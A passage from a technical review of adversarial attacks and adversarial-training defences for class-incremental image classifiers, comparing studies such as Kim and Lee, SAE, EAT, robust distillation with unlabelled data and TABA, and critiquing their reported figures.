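where $\epsilon^*_j$ is the current version's own safe distance. The alignment $\rho_{ij}$ is 1 when the old attack works as well as a fresh one, and an attack with zero or negative alignment doesn't work at any budget for which the approximation holds. In the two examples it is 1 and −1/3. Old attacks therefore work better if the versions are similar or if the current one has become more fragile. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) names the same two ingredients for separately trained models: the target's own vulnerability and its alignment with the model on which the attacker prepared the attack.

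### High success rates on the final model

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, tried this attack on incremental classifiers using Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. They made adversarial examples at each stage with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, then tested them on the model from the last stage. The learning methods included iCaRL and GDumb, which trains a fresh network on its stored images.

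The paper reports attack success rates, not falls in accuracy. Two of the rates are 0.697 and 0.836, so roughly 70% and 84% of the adversarial examples made on the earlier model fooled the final one. The table lists both under iCaRL, but the text attributes them to GDumb. Which method they belong to affects the explanation, because iCaRL continues from the old weights and distils the old outputs, while GDumb's successive networks share only training images. If the rates belonged to GDumb, shared images alone would be enough to keep old attacks working. The FGSM and PGD rows for iCaRL on MNIST are also identical, which is implausible for two attacks of different strength and may be a copying error.

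Kim and Lee name two main causes, similarity between the models of different stages and a gradual loss of robustness, which correspond to $\rho_{ij}$ and $\epsilon^*_j$ above. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) supports the similarity explanation. It found that in ordinary training, adversarial examples made in one pass over the data keep some of their strength in later passes, though the model changes less between passes than it does when learning new classes.

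To check for a loss of robustness, one can test each of two neighbouring stages on adversarial examples made on the other, as Kim and Lee did for stages 4 and 5. If the later model is more fragile, examples made on the earlier model should fool it more often than its examples fool the earlier model. But such a difference doesn't prove that robustness was lost. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found large differences between separately trained networks, where nothing had degraded over time. Examples made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but not the reverse.

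Kim and Lee then used Split CIFAR-100 to test three defences that build on adversarial training: TABA (Bai and colleagues), and FLAIR and FLAIR+ (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025, *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*). They judged none of them effective enough, citing a success rate of nearly 50%.

Retraining from scratch with a new random seed probably won't help much either, since Ding and colleagues found that such versions share many weaknesses. They made the versions differ by adding unrelated synthetic images to each one's training data. On CIFAR-10, an attack made on one version then fooled another only 19% of the time on average. But an attacker who combined the first seven versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time, or 22.5% with a filter that blocks suspicious inputs. Training each version also requires the full training set, which a continual learner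 doesn't have.

### Targeted attacks that wear off

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, start from the seemingly opposite finding that existing adversarial examples often fail after class-incremental updates. Their attacker has the first-stage model and the names of all the classes the classifier will ever learn, but no later weights or training data. The attacker seeks a single pattern of pixel changes that makes every later version classify any image as one chosen first-stage class.

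The classifiers learned CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100 in ten stages of ten classes, using nine different learning methods. The budget was 32/255, four times the usual 8/255. Liu and colleagues compared six existing attacks with their own, SAE, which combines the old model's gradients with a general image-and-text model's representation of the chosen class. They measured the share of altered images assigned to that class, averaged over all ten stages:

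| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six existing attacks | 12.95 | 4.27 |
| Best existing attack | 32.49 | 20.84 |
| SAE | 50.07 | 29.71 |

The headline improvement of 31.28% is in percentage points. It is the average of SAE's leads on the two datasets, 37.12 and 25.44 points, over the mean of six existing attacks, several of which almost never worked. SAE's leads over the best existing attack on each dataset are 17.6 and 8.9 points.

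The averages also include the first stage, where the attacker has the same model that is being attacked. Without that stage, SAE succeeds 35.45% of the time and its lead over the mean is 28.76 points. SAE is still a serious threat after the number of classes has grown from ten to a hundred, but its success depends heavily on the target. On CIFAR-100, average success over five learning methods ranges from 18.22% for "cloud" to 87.20% for "bicycle". It is below 50% for five of the ten targets in Liu and colleagues' figures, although they write that it exceeds 50% for all of them.

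Adversarial training reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. For iCaRL with "skyscraper" as the target, one of the easier targets, it lowered SAE's success rate from 70.97% to 41.26%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 75.28% to 61.57%.

### Why the two results differ

The main difference is that Kim and Lee count any wrong answer as a successful attack, whereas Liu and colleagues require one particular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues leave out untargeted attacks because a large enough change can mislead an incremental model, so they don't dispute Kim and Lee's finding.

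The same gap appears when attacks are passed between networks that were never updated. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) passed altered versions of 100 images between five ImageNet networks. Their main untargeted attack reduced the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%, but when they aimed for a particular class, the other networks chose it in 0% to 4% of cases. The boundary around the correct class, which is all an untargeted attack has to cross, lay in a similar place in all five networks, while the classes further out differed. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still describes targeted transfer as challenging.

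Adding classes probably widens the gap between the success rates of untargeted and targeted attacks. If the old classes' logits stayed the same, adding ninety classes could reduce the correct class's margin but never increase it, because the margin is measured against the highest logit among all the other classes. This makes an untargeted attack easier. A targeted attack gets harder because the chosen class's logit must now exceed 99 others instead of nine.

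Forgetting can also make targeted attacks look weaker and untargeted attacks look stronger. A network that no longer recognises skyscrapers will rarely predict "skyscraper", whatever an attacker does to the image. This may explain why SAE scored only 9.38% on CIFAR-100 against a network with no remedy for forgetting, compared with 37.56% against one with replay. An untargeted attack on the network with no remedy would seem to work very well, unless the tester counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

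### Does distillation keep old attacks working?

Distillation holds the new model close to the old one, so it could preserve the old model's weaknesses. The results for MIFGSM, a repeated-gradient attack that uses only the first-stage model, give some indication of whether it does. The reported averages include stage 1, but they still put limits on the average over the nine later stages. If the reported average is $S$ per cent, the ten stages add up to $10S$, of which the first contributes between 0 and 100. The later stages therefore average between $(10S-100)/9$, or zero if that is negative, and $10S/9$.

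| Learning method | What it carries over | CIFAR-100: reported | Later stages | ImageNet-100: reported | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetune | Weights only | 7.29 | 0–8.1 | 9.80 | 0–10.9 |
| Replay | Stored images | 13.41 | 3.8–14.9 | 9.36 | 0–10.4 |
| iCaRL | Stored images, old outputs | 17.94 | 8.8–19.9 | 11.08 | 1.2–12.3 |
| DER | Stored images, frozen old parts | 36.85 | 29.8–40.9 | 26.23 | 18.0–29.1 |
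| PodNet | Stored images, old internal features | 44.17 | 38.0–49.1 | 68.02 | 64.5–75.6 |

DER here is most likely Dynamically Expandable Representation, which freezes its old feature extractors and adds a new one at each stage. Liu and colleagues cite the Dark Experience Replay paper for DER, but they group the method with those that expand the network.

Attacks made on an earlier version of the model succeed only slightly more often against iCaRL, which distils outputs, than against plain replay. They succeed far more often against PodNet, which also distils the network's internal features. This is probably not because PodNet remembers old classes better, at least on CIFAR-100, where its average clean accuracy is 55.65%, compared with iCaRL's 62.85%. Judging by DER's results, freezing old parts of the network may have a similar effect without distillation. The methods also differ in other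 ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one mechanism.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*. They altered ImageNet images to fool a large network, the teacher, and showed the images that succeeded to smaller networks. The images fooled an independently trained small network 44.2% of the time, and networks distilled from the teacher 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar test with images made against an unrelated network, distilled and independent networks were fooled about equally often, so distillation had passed on the teacher's particular weaknesses rather than making the smaller networks easier to fool in general. The effect disappeared when the teacher was a transformer and the distilled network was convolutional, but successive incremental models normally share an architecture.

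The kind of distillation also matters, but it doesn't neatly explain the PodNet result. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (2020) found more transfer with methods that preserve the relations between examples than with methods that match outputs, but low transfer with FitNet, which matches internal features.

Distillation probably keeps some old attacks working. In the direct test, it raised an already high transfer rate by four to eight percentage points. Unlike the students in that test, an incremental model starts from its predecessor's weights, so distillation could have a larger or smaller effect on it. Training the same replay method with and without its distillation term, and comparing transfer at similar clean accuracy, would measure this effect.

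### Filling in a transfer table

A transfer table has one row for each stage at which the tester makes adversarial examples and one column for each stage at which the tester tries them out. For ten stages, the published work covers these cells:

| Made at stage | Tried at 1 | Tried at 2–9 | Tried at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Targeted | Targeted | Both |
| 2–9 | – | – | Untargeted |
| 10 | – | – | Untargeted |

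The targeted results, from Liu and colleagues, are in the first row, and the figures quoted above are averages over that row. Kim and Lee's main results are in the last column. Apart from their comparison of stages 4 and 5, neither study shows how well an attack made halfway through the sequence works one or two updates later, which is probably the more common case for a classifier that is updated often.

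The tester fills the table by saving the altered images from every stage and running each later model on all of them. This adds little computation to that of attacking each stage's model, because testing a saved image takes one forward pass and no gradients. Images that failed against the old model should stay in the set, since they may fool a newer one, as the cat did. Ding and colleagues leave them out because their attacker submits only examples that have already worked.

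The tester starts with the diagonal, which holds the results of attacking each model with examples made on that model. If an attack made on an earlier version fools a model more often than the new attack in the same column, the new attack was too weak. Each row shows, from left to right, how long a leaked version stays useful to an attacker.

Comparing the rows in a column shows which leaked version is the most dangerous, but only if every row uses the same classes. Kim and Lee test each row on the classes the model had seen by then, so on CIFAR-100 the first row covers ten classes and the ninth covers ninety. A difference between those rows could come from the age of the attack or from the classes. Using only first-stage images in every row avoids this.

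Each column also needs a control, which is the same attack made on a network trained separately on the same classes as the leaked version. If adversarial examples from that network fool the current model 60% of the time and those from the leaked version fool it 70% of the time, the leak accounts for ten percentage points. The other 60 points come from the general tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models, which keeping old versions secret would not prevent.

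## Adversarial training on a sequence of tasks

Adversarial training is the obvious defence for an incremental classifier, and the first attempts date from 2022. Some did more than add an attack to the training loop. One changed the training images, and another let the network grow.

### Training on robust features

Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2022) changed the images. In *Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, they start from the idea that networks rely on features of two kinds. A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change to the image:

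$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

The outline of a truck might meet both conditions, while a faint texture might meet only the first. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier produced a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, whose images keep mostly robust features, and a "non-robust" version. A network trained in the ordinary way on the robust images has few other features to rely on, so its training doesn't need to include attacks.

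Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool trained five networks in the class-incremental setting, with two classes in the first stage and one more in each of the next eight. Each network had a replay buffer of 16,000 images. These are the average clean accuracies in per cent after the last stage:

| New images | Replayed images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 88.20 |
| Standard | Standard and robust | 85.99 |
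| Standard | Standard and non-robust | 82.72 |
| Robust | Robust and standard | 83.12 |
| Non-robust | Non-robust and standard | 80.40 |

Under FGSM and PGD, the network trained on robust images kept the most accuracy. The one that only replayed some robust images came second, and the two that used non-robust images came last. The network trained on robust images also did best on 12 of 19 types of ordinary image corruption, such as noise and blur. If the ranking under these attacks is right, a defender could gain some robustness by changing only what goes into the buffer, while losing about two points of clean accuracy.

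But these were transfer attacks, not white-box ones. Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool made all the altered images on a separate VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, then showed them to all five classifiers. An ordinary VGG16 presumably relies heavily on non-robust features, so its attacks should work best on classifiers that rely on them too. In the previous section's terms, the robust-feature network may have had a low alignment $\rho_{ij}$ with VGG16 without having a larger safe distance $\epsilon^*_j$. Attacking each network with its own gradients would settle this.

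The setup was also generous. The buffer held 16,000 images, almost a third of the CIFAR-10 training set. Making the robust images required first adversarially training a network on all ten classes, which a continual learner can't do before its first stage.

One of the side findings is also doubtful. The network trained on non-robust images improved from about 45% after the first stage to about 52% after the second, which Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool take as a sign that non-robust features carry knowledge from one task to another. However, the first stage has only two classes, so 45% is worse than guessing. The second stage was probably also the first time this network trained on standard images, through its buffer, which alone could explain the improvement.

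Later work is mostly about ordinary forgetting. Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2023), in *The Importance of Robust Features in Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, proposed robust features as a remedy. Robust Rehearsal, the method in *Brain-Inspired Continual Learning* (2024), removes the need for a pretrained network. It distils robust images from the learner itself, replays them during the next task, and then revises them using what the network has just learned, a step called re-consolidation. Networks performed better with Robust Rehearsal than without it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of helicopter attitude images. These results are evidence of better memory, but a defender would still have to measure robust accuracy.

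### Adversarial training in a growing network

Chou, Huang and Lee (2022) brought adversarial training into continual learning in *Continual Learning with Adversarial Training to Enhance Robustness of Image Recognition Models*. *A continual learning framework to train robust image recognition models* (2024) revises and extends their training module. In the revised design, the network trains on images altered by PGD. The algorithm then prunes the less important weights, keeps the rest fixed to preserve what the network has learned, and uses the freed capacity for the next task. If that isn't enough, the algorithm enlarges the network. Because later training can't change the fixed weights, this protects robustness as well as clean accuracy, at least as long as the network uses the right weights for each input. Methods of this type usually ensure that by telling the network which task an image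 belongs to.

The framework is intended to help devices with little memory keep up with new attacks, and its developers report that it worked in their experiments. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) also study a sequence of attacks in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They tried more than 100 attack combinations on three image datasets, and their regularisation term improved robust accuracy with little extra training time. In that setting, the classes can stay the same and the defender can keep training on all of their images. An incremental classifier has lost most of the images that its old boundaries depend on, so a good result against a sequence of attacks doesn't show that a method will work for a sequence of classes.

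### The plain combination

The most direct approach is to take an incremental method with replay and distillation, such as iCaRL, and replace every training image with an adversarial version. Bai and colleagues write this out. For each image, whether new or from the buffer, PGD produces an altered version $x_{\text{adv}}$ by raising the classification loss, as in ordinary adversarial training. The network then minimises

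$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCL}}=\underbrace{-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}_o\cup\mathcal{C}_n}y_i\log p_i(x_{\text{adv}})}_{\text{classification loss }\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}}\;\underbrace{-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}_o}p_i^*\log p_i(x_{\text{adv}})}_{\text{distillation loss }\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_o$ and $\mathcal{C}_n$ are the old and new classes, $p$ is the current network's output and $p^*$ is the old network's. On CIFAR-10, training with this objective raised iCaRL's robust accuracy under PGD from 1% with no defence to about 37%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was less than half of that. The objective has several weaknesses.

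The attack maximises only the classification loss, so it searches for images that the current network gets wrong. These aren't necessarily the images on which the current network differs most from the old one.

The distillation target can also be poor. In the earlier example of the cat, new weights of $(3,-2)$ with $b=-0.1$ left the clean score at 0.6, so distillation on the clean image had nothing to penalise. If an attacker changes each value by 0.1, the new network's score falls to 0.1 and the old network's to 0.3. Distillation on the altered image penalises this gap of 0.2, which is an improvement over using the clean image. But if the old network is wrong about the altered image, the new network learns to copy the mistake.

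The old network cannot classify images of new classes correctly. Suppose it was trained on automobiles and the new class is trucks. Its output $p^*$ for a truck may put most of the probability on "automobile". The distillation loss then pushes the new network towards "automobile", while the classification loss pushes it towards "truck".

Cho and colleagues found this kind of conflict between new and old knowledge when they combined incremental learning with existing forms of adversarial training. In a robust network the loss is normally flat around each image, but they found that this flatness disappeared, which corresponds to a rise in the sensitivity $\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$. This fits with the results of *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, where the most consistent gains came from a module that smooths the network's response around each input. Mi and colleagues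 name accelerated forgetting and gradient obfuscation as the main obstacles.

### Ten thousand attacks on two classes

Another weakness is simply the number of images from each class. Bai and colleagues use a buffer of 2,000 images, divided equally among the old classes. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class and two new classes per stage, this gives:

| Stage | Old classes | Images per old class | Images per new class | Ratio |
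|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 500 | 5,000 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 6 | about 333 | 5,000 | 1 to 15 |
| 5 | 8 | 250 | 5,000 | 1 to 20 |

From the second stage on, each pass over the data covers about 12,000 images, 10,000 of them new. Seven-step PGD uses 35,000 gradient computations per pass to attack each new class and, in the last stage, 1,750 to attack each old one. An average batch of 128 images in that stage contains about 53 images of each new class and fewer than three of each old class.

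Ordinary incremental training has the same imbalance in its images, but adversarial training can make the consequences worse. Suppose that a network has reduced every image to one number. For an old class, the numbers follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. For a new class, the mean is +2. The network answers "old" below a boundary $b$ and "new" above it. An attacker can shift any number by up to $\epsilon$, which in effect moves the two means closer together, to $\pm(2-\epsilon)$. The boundary with the fewest expected training errors under attack is

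$$b=\frac{\ln(n_{\text{old}}/n_{\text{new}})}{2\,(2-\epsilon)},$$

where $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of training images. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives ordinary training. With equal numbers of images the boundary is at zero either way. With 250 old images and 5,000 new ones, ordinary training puts it at −0.75, and adversarial training with $\epsilon=1$ puts it at −1.5, twice as far into the old class's territory. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution, with robust accuracy measured at $\epsilon=1$:

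| Training | Old class, clean | Old class, robust | New class, clean | New class, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, ordinary or adversarial | 97.7 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| 1 to 20, ordinary | 89.4 | 59.9 | 99.7 | 96.0 |
| 1 to 20, adversarial | 69.1 | 30.9 | 99.98 | 99.4 |

With this imbalance, adversarial training roughly halves the robust accuracy of the old class compared with ordinary training. Attacked images from the two classes overlap more, and where they overlap, misclassifying the class with fewer images gives a lower overall error. The example leaves out the main benefit of adversarial training: a real network can switch to features that are harder to attack. That is presumably why the plain combination still does far better than no defence. But the boundary between old and new classes can be badly placed even if the features are good.

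Showing each old image 20 times as often would equalise the counts and put the boundary back at zero in the example, which takes the two distributions as known. In practice, the network would have to learn the extent of a class from 250 images, and repeating them adds no information about the rest of the class. Adversarial training also needs more data than ordinary training, as Bai and colleagues point out.

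### Generating the attacks on a separate model

Kwon and Kim (2023) identify the same problem in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning*. In their account, the shortage of old images leads to another imbalance, in the number of attacks per task. The many attacks on new images extend into the region of the old classes, which have few clean images to counter them. This moves the boundary away from its best position and lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

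Their remedy, External Adversarial Training (EAT), moves the attack to another network:

1. At each stage, adversarially train a separate, external model on the images of the current task.
2. Use this model to generate adversarial examples from those images.
3. Add these examples to the training of the main classifier, which otherwise learns with replay as usual.

An external model trained only on trucks and ships can be used to find changes that make a truck resemble a ship, but not to target "automobile", because it has no such class. The altered trucks are thus much less likely to fall in the region of automobiles. In the one-dimensional example, this would move the boundary from −1.5 back to only about −0.75, because the ordinary imbalance remains.

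Kwon and Kim illustrated the distortion on a toy problem and then applied EAT to experience replay, DER and DER++. They report that EAT improves both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training. The clean gain is easy to believe because EAT removes many of the altered new images that compete with the old classes, but the robust gain needs more evidence. They tested it with only four steps of PGD, fewer even than the seven used by Bai and colleagues.

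EAT may also be weak against attacks that cross the boundary between old and new classes. It avoids distorting this boundary by not training against such attacks, so nothing directly protects it. A real attacker can push an image of a truck towards any of the ten classes, including the eight that the external model has never learned. EAT's adversarial examples are also transferred attacks, so they are probably weaker than fresh ones. A useful test would compare EAT with the plain combination separately for attacks that end in a class from the same stage and attacks that end in a class from another stage.

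EAT also requires extra computation because a second network must be adversarially trained at every stage, but the main classifier doesn't need its own PGD runs. It still learns from only 250 images of each old class.

### Replacing old images with unlabelled ones

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) address the shortage directly in *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) had used unlabelled images to reduce ordinary forgetting in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, and Chen and colleagues extended the idea to robustness.

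For CIFAR-10, they keep 100 labelled images per class. At each later stage, they search a large public collection for the images whose internal features lie closest to those of the stored ones, and take 5,000 per class. That is as many images as each class originally had. The images have no labels, so they can't enter the classification loss, but distillation only needs the old network's output. Robust distillation minimises

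$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{U}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{KD}\big(p(x+\delta),\,p^*(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unlabelled images and $\mathcal{KD}$ is the distillation loss. This differs from the plain combination in two ways. The attack now maximises the distillation loss, so it searches for the change that moves the new network furthest from the old one's answer. And the target is the old network's answer to the clean image. For the cat, the new network's score of 0.1 under attack would count against the old clean score of 0.6, a gap of 0.5 instead of 0.2.

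One variant matches the networks' internal features instead of their outputs. A further term, taken from the defence TRADES, penalises differences between the new network's outputs for $x+\delta$ and for $x$. The classifier has two output layers on top of shared features. One trains on batches with equal numbers of examples from each class and is better at old classes, while the other trains on random batches and is better at new ones. An optional step combines their outputs.

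Chen and colleagues trained with ten steps of PGD and tested with 20, both with a budget of 8/255. These are some of their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 after five stages:

| Training | Oldest task | Newest task | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once, few stored images | 22.18 | 7.66 | 13.71 |
| In stages, distillation on clean images | 4.10 | 24.20 | 10.81 |
| In stages, robust distillation | 21.00 | 16.30 | 21.67 |
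| The same, with the TRADES term | 37.00 | 5.10 | 23.86 |
| The same, with combined output layers | 48.15 | 42.75 | 40.15 |
| All classes at once, all labelled images | 54.00 | 21.35 | 40.39 |

The method in the second row combines adversarial training on the labelled images with ordinary distillation on the unlabelled ones. It has a lower mean than a network trained only on a few stored images, even though it uses far more data. Replacing ordinary distillation with robust distillation doubles the mean, so unlabelled images help robustness much more when training includes attacks on them.

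Robust distillation also changes which tasks are weak. With clean distillation, the model has almost no robust accuracy on the oldest task. With robust distillation and the TRADES term, robust accuracy on that task rises to 37%, but on the newest task it falls to 5.1%. The newest task is probably hard, since joint training also does worst on it, but joint training still reaches 21.35%. This looks like the conflict that Cho and colleagues describe, with the old classes now favoured over the new ones.

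Combining the two output layers adds 16.3 points, which is most of the headline result. Chen and colleagues stress that the final figure is only 0.24 points below joint training, which they treat as an upper bound. It isn't a true upper bound, because the incremental classifier has twice the joint network's robust accuracy on the newest task. The joint network learned only from labelled data, and unlabelled images can improve robustness in ordinary training too. A fairer control would give the joint network the same unlabelled images and both output layers. It also matters that PGD targets the combined answer, because attacking only one layer could overstate the benefit of combining them.

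The gap is larger on CIFAR-100. With ten stored images per class, robust distillation and combined output layers reach 14.78%, compared with 21.68% for joint training. Chen and colleagues recommend matching features for robustness in their summary, but the best version of that reaches only 30.25% on CIFAR-10.

### When unlabelled data are a realistic assumption

The CIFAR experiments are close to the best case because CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of the default source, 80 Million Tiny Images. A search for neighbours of a stored truck image could return the deleted training images unless someone removes them from the source first. The collection's creators withdrew it in June 2020, after Chen and colleagues had finished most of their experiments. When Chen and colleagues used small versions of ImageNet images instead, clean accuracy for the undefended version of the method fell only from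 74.37% to 72.57%, and they report that robust accuracy also held up. But this is a mild test, because ImageNet also contains many photographs of everyday objects.

The search doesn't have to be very precise, since randomly chosen unlabelled images also gave better robust accuracy than using none, although nearest neighbours worked best. The number of stored images matters more. In the version that matches features and adds the TRADES term, mean robust accuracy rose from 17.30% with ten stored images per class to 21.89% with 20 and 24.67% with 100, with the same number of unlabelled images each time.

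Saving storage is a weak reason to use this method on small images. Five thousand CIFAR images take up about 15 megabytes uncompressed, so a defender who is allowed to keep them usually should. The method makes more sense when a contract or privacy rule forbids keeping most of the old data but allows a small sample, and when similar images are public. A classifier of vehicles or household objects could meet both conditions, but a classifier of medical scans or one factory's product defects often couldn't, because no large public collection resembles its old classes. To reduce the risks of searching an open collection, Chen and colleagues suggest using only authorised public datasets and filtering out sensitive images. Restricting the search to authorised datasets would also make it harder for an attacker to plant images for the search to find.

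## Keeping old decision boundaries in place

Unlabelled images can replace old training data only where suitable images exist. A defender with a small buffer, or none, can still try to stop later training from moving the boundaries the classifier has already learned. Bai and colleagues add training samples near the boundary. Cho and colleagues make the new network respond to attacks as the old one did. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, block weight updates that would change the network's behaviour on old tasks.

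### Training on mixtures of old and new images

Bai and colleagues address a weakness in iCaRL's buffer, which holds images close to the average of their class. These central images contribute little to adversarial training because an attacker can most easily push an image across the decision boundary when the image is already near it. Storing boundary samples instead is disputed, and when Bai and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, it helped very slightly under PGD and hurt under AutoAttack. They therefore keep the central images and create boundary samples during training, a method they call Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA).

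TABA adapts Mixup, which blends two random training images and their labels in a random proportion. Each stage runs as follows:

1. Copy the previous network, and combine the new images with the stored ones.
2. Attack every training image with PGD, as adversarial training requires anyway. If the network misclassifies the altered version, put the original image on a list of boundary samples for the next pass over the data. (In the first pass, the list contains every image.)
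3. Draw an old-class image $x_o$ and a new-class image $x_n$ from the list. Mix them and their labels, with $\lambda$ between 0.45 and 0.55:

$$\bar x=\lambda x_o+(1-\lambda)x_n,\qquad \bar y=\lambda y_o+(1-\lambda)y_n$$

4. Attack the mixture with PGD.
5. Train on the altered mixtures and the altered ordinary images together, with the same classification and distillation losses for both.
6. At the end of the stage, refill the buffer with the images closest to their class averages.

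Take a stored automobile and a new truck, with $\lambda=0.48$. A pixel with the value 200 in the automobile and 100 in the truck becomes $0.48\times200+0.52\times100=148$. With a budget of 8, the attack can then move it anywhere between 140 and 156. The label is 48% automobile and 52% truck, so the classification loss is

$$-0.48\log p_{\text{automobile}}-0.52\log p_{\text{truck}}.$$

If the network assigns 95% probability to "truck" and 5% to "automobile", the loss is 1.46. The lowest possible loss is 0.69, which the network reaches when its probabilities match the label. The two logits then differ by only 0.08, so the mixture lies almost exactly on the boundary. Training on it therefore moves the boundary to about halfway between the two images.

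The distillation loss shifts this point. The old network was never trained on trucks and might give the mixture a 90% probability of being an automobile. The sum of the two losses is then lowest when the new network assigns 69% to "automobile" and 26% to "truck", which places the boundary closer to the truck. This could be useful, because the imbalance in the training data pushes the boundary the other way.

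The earlier one-dimensional example shows how the mixtures could counteract the imbalance. With 250 old images and 5,000 new ones, adversarial training put the boundary at −1.5 instead of zero. An attack with $\epsilon=1$ then fools the network on 69% of the old images but only 0.6% of the new ones, giving about 173 old and 31 new boundary samples. The old samples average −1.49 and the new ones −0.82, so their mixtures lie around −1.16. Training on the mixtures moves the boundary back towards the new class. If it moved all the way to −1.16, the next round of mixtures would average about −0.91, and further rounds would approach zero. In practice, the 5,000 ordinary new images keep pushing the boundary towards the old class.

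Every TABA mixture combines an old class with a new one, and the network had no boundary between those two classes before. TABA is therefore better understood as a way to place new boundaries without sacrificing the old classes, although Bai and colleagues say that the mixtures help maintain the boundaries from the previous stage. No mixtures cover the boundary between two old classes, such as automobiles and birds, which still depends on replay and distillation.

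### TABA's results

Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in five stages, with the buffer and PGD settings described earlier. For one version of CIFAR-100, they drew the number of classes per stage at random, between 5 and 45, and averaged three runs. Each cell lists clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack, in that order.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, equal stages | CIFAR-100, unequal stages |
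|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, no defence | 67.17 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 58.31 / 0.53 / 0.00 | 49.68 / 0.04 / 0.01 |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 60.36 / 36.83 / 16.71 | 46.67 / 16.67 / 9.99 | 44.55 / 17.49 / 9.71 |
| The same, with Mixup | 46.96 / 33.11 / 20.36 | 46.58 / 16.86 / 10.03 | 28.53 / 16.08 / 11.77 |
| The same, with TABA | 65.97 / 38.41 / 19.74 | 45.16 / 18.71 / 11.21 | 42.79 / 18.72 / 11.43 |

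On CIFAR-10, TABA improves on plain adversarial training in all three measures and nearly matches the undefended network's clean accuracy. But Mixup scores higher than TABA under AutoAttack, the stronger test. TABA's advantage over Mixup is its clean accuracy, which is 19 points higher. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100 when the stages are unequal. When they are equal, TABA has slightly lower clean accuracy than Mixup but scores higher under both attacks.

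These leads are small. TABA beats plain adversarial training under AutoAttack by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 with equal stages. Bai and colleagues kept the class order fixed and reported no spread for the equal-stage results, so a difference of a point or less could be noise.

They also turned Mixup into TABA one change at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
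|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 46.96 | 33.11 | 20.36 |
| Using only boundary samples | 54.84 | 31.09 | 15.45 |
| Also pairing old with new classes | 59.61 | 32.18 | 15.87 |
| Also restricting $\lambda$ to 0.45–0.55 | 65.97 | 38.41 | 19.74 |

Clean accuracy rises with every change, but choosing boundary samples, the idea that gives the method its name, lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by almost five points. Before the last change, the method is less robust than plain adversarial training under both attacks. The last change, restricting $\lambda$ to a narrow range, makes up for this. The restriction makes sense because a mixture with $\lambda=0.1$ is a truck with a faint trace of automobile, far from the middle. But Bai and colleagues never tested the narrow range without the other two changes, so it may be the only part that matters.

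### A replication that found no benefit

Cho and colleagues implemented TABA themselves because its code is not public. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and buffer size, they got very different results:

| Method | Source of the result | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL with adversarial training | Bai and colleagues | 60.36 | 16.71 |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | Cho and colleagues | 57.78 | 25.87 |
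| TABA, $\lambda$ between 0.45 and 0.55 | Bai and colleagues | 65.97 | 19.74 |
| TABA, $\lambda=0.5$ | Cho and colleagues | 40.48 | 18.45 |
| TABA, $\lambda=0$ | Cho and colleagues | 59.94 | 24.18 |

In their version, mixing in equal parts lowers robust accuracy by more than seven points, and the best $\lambda$ is close to zero. In the formula above, $\lambda=0$ leaves the new image unmixed, so the best version of TABA only repeats new images that are difficult for the network to classify. Even that version is slightly less robust than training without TABA.

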